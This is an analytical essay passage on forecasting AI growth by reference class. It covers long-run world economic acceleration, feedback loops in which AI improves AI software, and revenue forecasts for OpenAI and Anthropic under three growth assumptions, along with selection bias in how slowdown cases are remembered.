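The growth of the world economy over thousands of years is evidence against grouping AI with the cases that slowed. Robin Hanson, in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), treated farming and industry as earlier jumps to much faster growth and asked whether machine intelligence could cause another. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson noted that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a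 few decades.

David Roodman, Davidson's colleague, fitted an equation to data going back to 10,000 BC in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Extended forwards, it makes output infinite by 2047. In a simpler version, growth is 3% a year now and rises in proportion to output, so output doubles in 17 years, again in 8 and again in 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 33 years. Real output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail before that point.

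Growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating long ago. American output per head has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years. Davidson attributes this to the end of a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke from about 1880, when richer families had fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output could pay for more AI systems, which would restart the loop.

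Davidson suggests giving more weight to the steady 2% trend when forecasting the near future, because its data are more recent and more reliable, and more weight to the long acceleration when forecasting the distant future. He concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also thinks stagnation is plausible, because a slower-growing population will supply fewer new researchers while ideas keep getting harder to find.

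World history is a reference class with only one case, and the figures for most of it are guesses. It is better evidence that a feedback loop can speed up growth than of when AI might do so.

### When AI does AI research

Eth and Davidson study a narrower feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but further improvements also take more work to find. Which effect wins depends on *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of performance then takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of

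2^(1/*r* − 1)

Growth stays exponential only if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and progress gradually fades. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days, and the pattern continues until *r* falls.

Estimates of *r* come from comparing past progress with growth in the number of researchers. One set of studies puts it at 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4). Eth and Davidson raise the image recognition estimate to between 1 and 4 to include improvements that efficiency measures don't capture, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had growing computing power for experiments. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware once AI can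 do all AI research.

An *r* above 1 is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as they have in other industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A fixed number of researchers would therefore have made slower and slower progress. But if AI can do the research, the number of researchers is not fixed, and progress can speed up as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for *r* in hardware, covering a period that includes the decades when chip ideas were getting harder to find, though they suspect the estimate is too high.

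Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up without any more people or computing power. The loop's strength has to exceed 1:

strength = return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The first term is estimated at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. For the loop to be strong enough, each index point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, a little over half of what is needed.

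The calculation is sensitive to its first term. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the 9% rise exceeds it. But the engineers probably overstated their gains. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the rise would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough, and think the loop is getting stronger.

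Even a loop that passed the test might pass it only briefly. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and however much the process improves, training can't become more than twice as efficient. AI might also get better at coding and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. AI research could then accelerate while productivity growth hardly changed.

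If Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate is right, AI still depends on inputs from outside the loop, as processors did, and its growth should slow when growth in computing power slows. A strong enough loop would take AI out of that class, at least for a time.

### What the choice of class does to a revenue forecast

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in August 2026. Three reference classes give very different forecasts for August 2028:

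| Class | Growth | Run rate in August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion | 1.3× a year | $177 billion |
| New industries whose growth fades | 2×, then 1.5× | $315 billion |
| AI companies' own recent record | 3× a year | $945 billion |

The growth rates for fading industries are only an illustration. The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest after just two years.

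All three are possible, but each requires something specific to happen. By the end of October the run rate had reached $131 billion or $151 billion, depending on which report of OpenAI's revenue is right. To reach $177 billion, the two companies would have to grow only 10% to 19% a year from then on, less than the median for Burnham's seven companies. To reach $945 billion while keeping a tenth of the value they create, they would have to make all remote work about 43% more productive, based on Burnham's estimate of what that work is worth.

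After three months, the three paths would have reached $112 billion, $125 billion and $138 billion. The lower reported total is between $125 billion and $138 billion, and the higher one is above $138 billion. That is some evidence against the slowest path, but three months of unaudited figures are not enough to judge a two-year forecast.

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose can give each class a weight. With 25% on the slowest path, 50% on the middle one and 25% on the fastest, the average forecast is $438 billion and the median is $315 billion. More than half of that average comes from the fastest path, so moving 15 percentage points of weight from it to the middle path lowers the average to $344 billion without changing the median. The average is more useful to investors who care about total returns, while the middle path is a better answer for someone asked for the most likely figure.

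The weight given to each past case should depend on which causes of slowing are likely to apply within the forecast period. Over two years, a shortage of chips or a pause in training is more relevant than the output of the world economy. The weights should also differ by question. For the length of tasks AI can do, processors are a better comparison than large companies, because markets fill up but nobody has found a similar limit on task length. For revenue, the company records should get more weight.

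### The slowdowns people remember

Any list of famous slowdowns overstates how often growth slows, because the cases became famous by slowing. Suppose 60 of 100 fast-growing trends slow within ten years. If people later write about 30 of those 60 but only two of the other 40, then 30 of the 32 cases in the literature are slowdowns. A reader of that literature would put the chance of slowing at 94% when it was 60%.

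Selection can also favour cases that kept growing. Solar power is a popular example because it kept beating its forecasts, and few people cite the technologies that stalled early. Burnham's list of companies contains only successes. AI is itself a selected case, since its fast growth is the reason people ask which reference class it belongs to.

The remedy is to choose cases by how they looked at the start, before their outcomes were known. Pritchett and Summers did this by using every country with enough data, and Mauboussin and colleagues did much the same with large companies. In both samples, very fast growth usually faded within a few years. Farmer and Lafond came close to doing this for technologies, and in their sample past cost trends continued with little sign of slowing. The results therefore differ between classes of cases, even when the cases are chosen carefully. Growth in AI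 capability looks more like the fall in technology costs, which tended to continue, while growth in AI revenue looks more like growth in company sales, which tended to slow.
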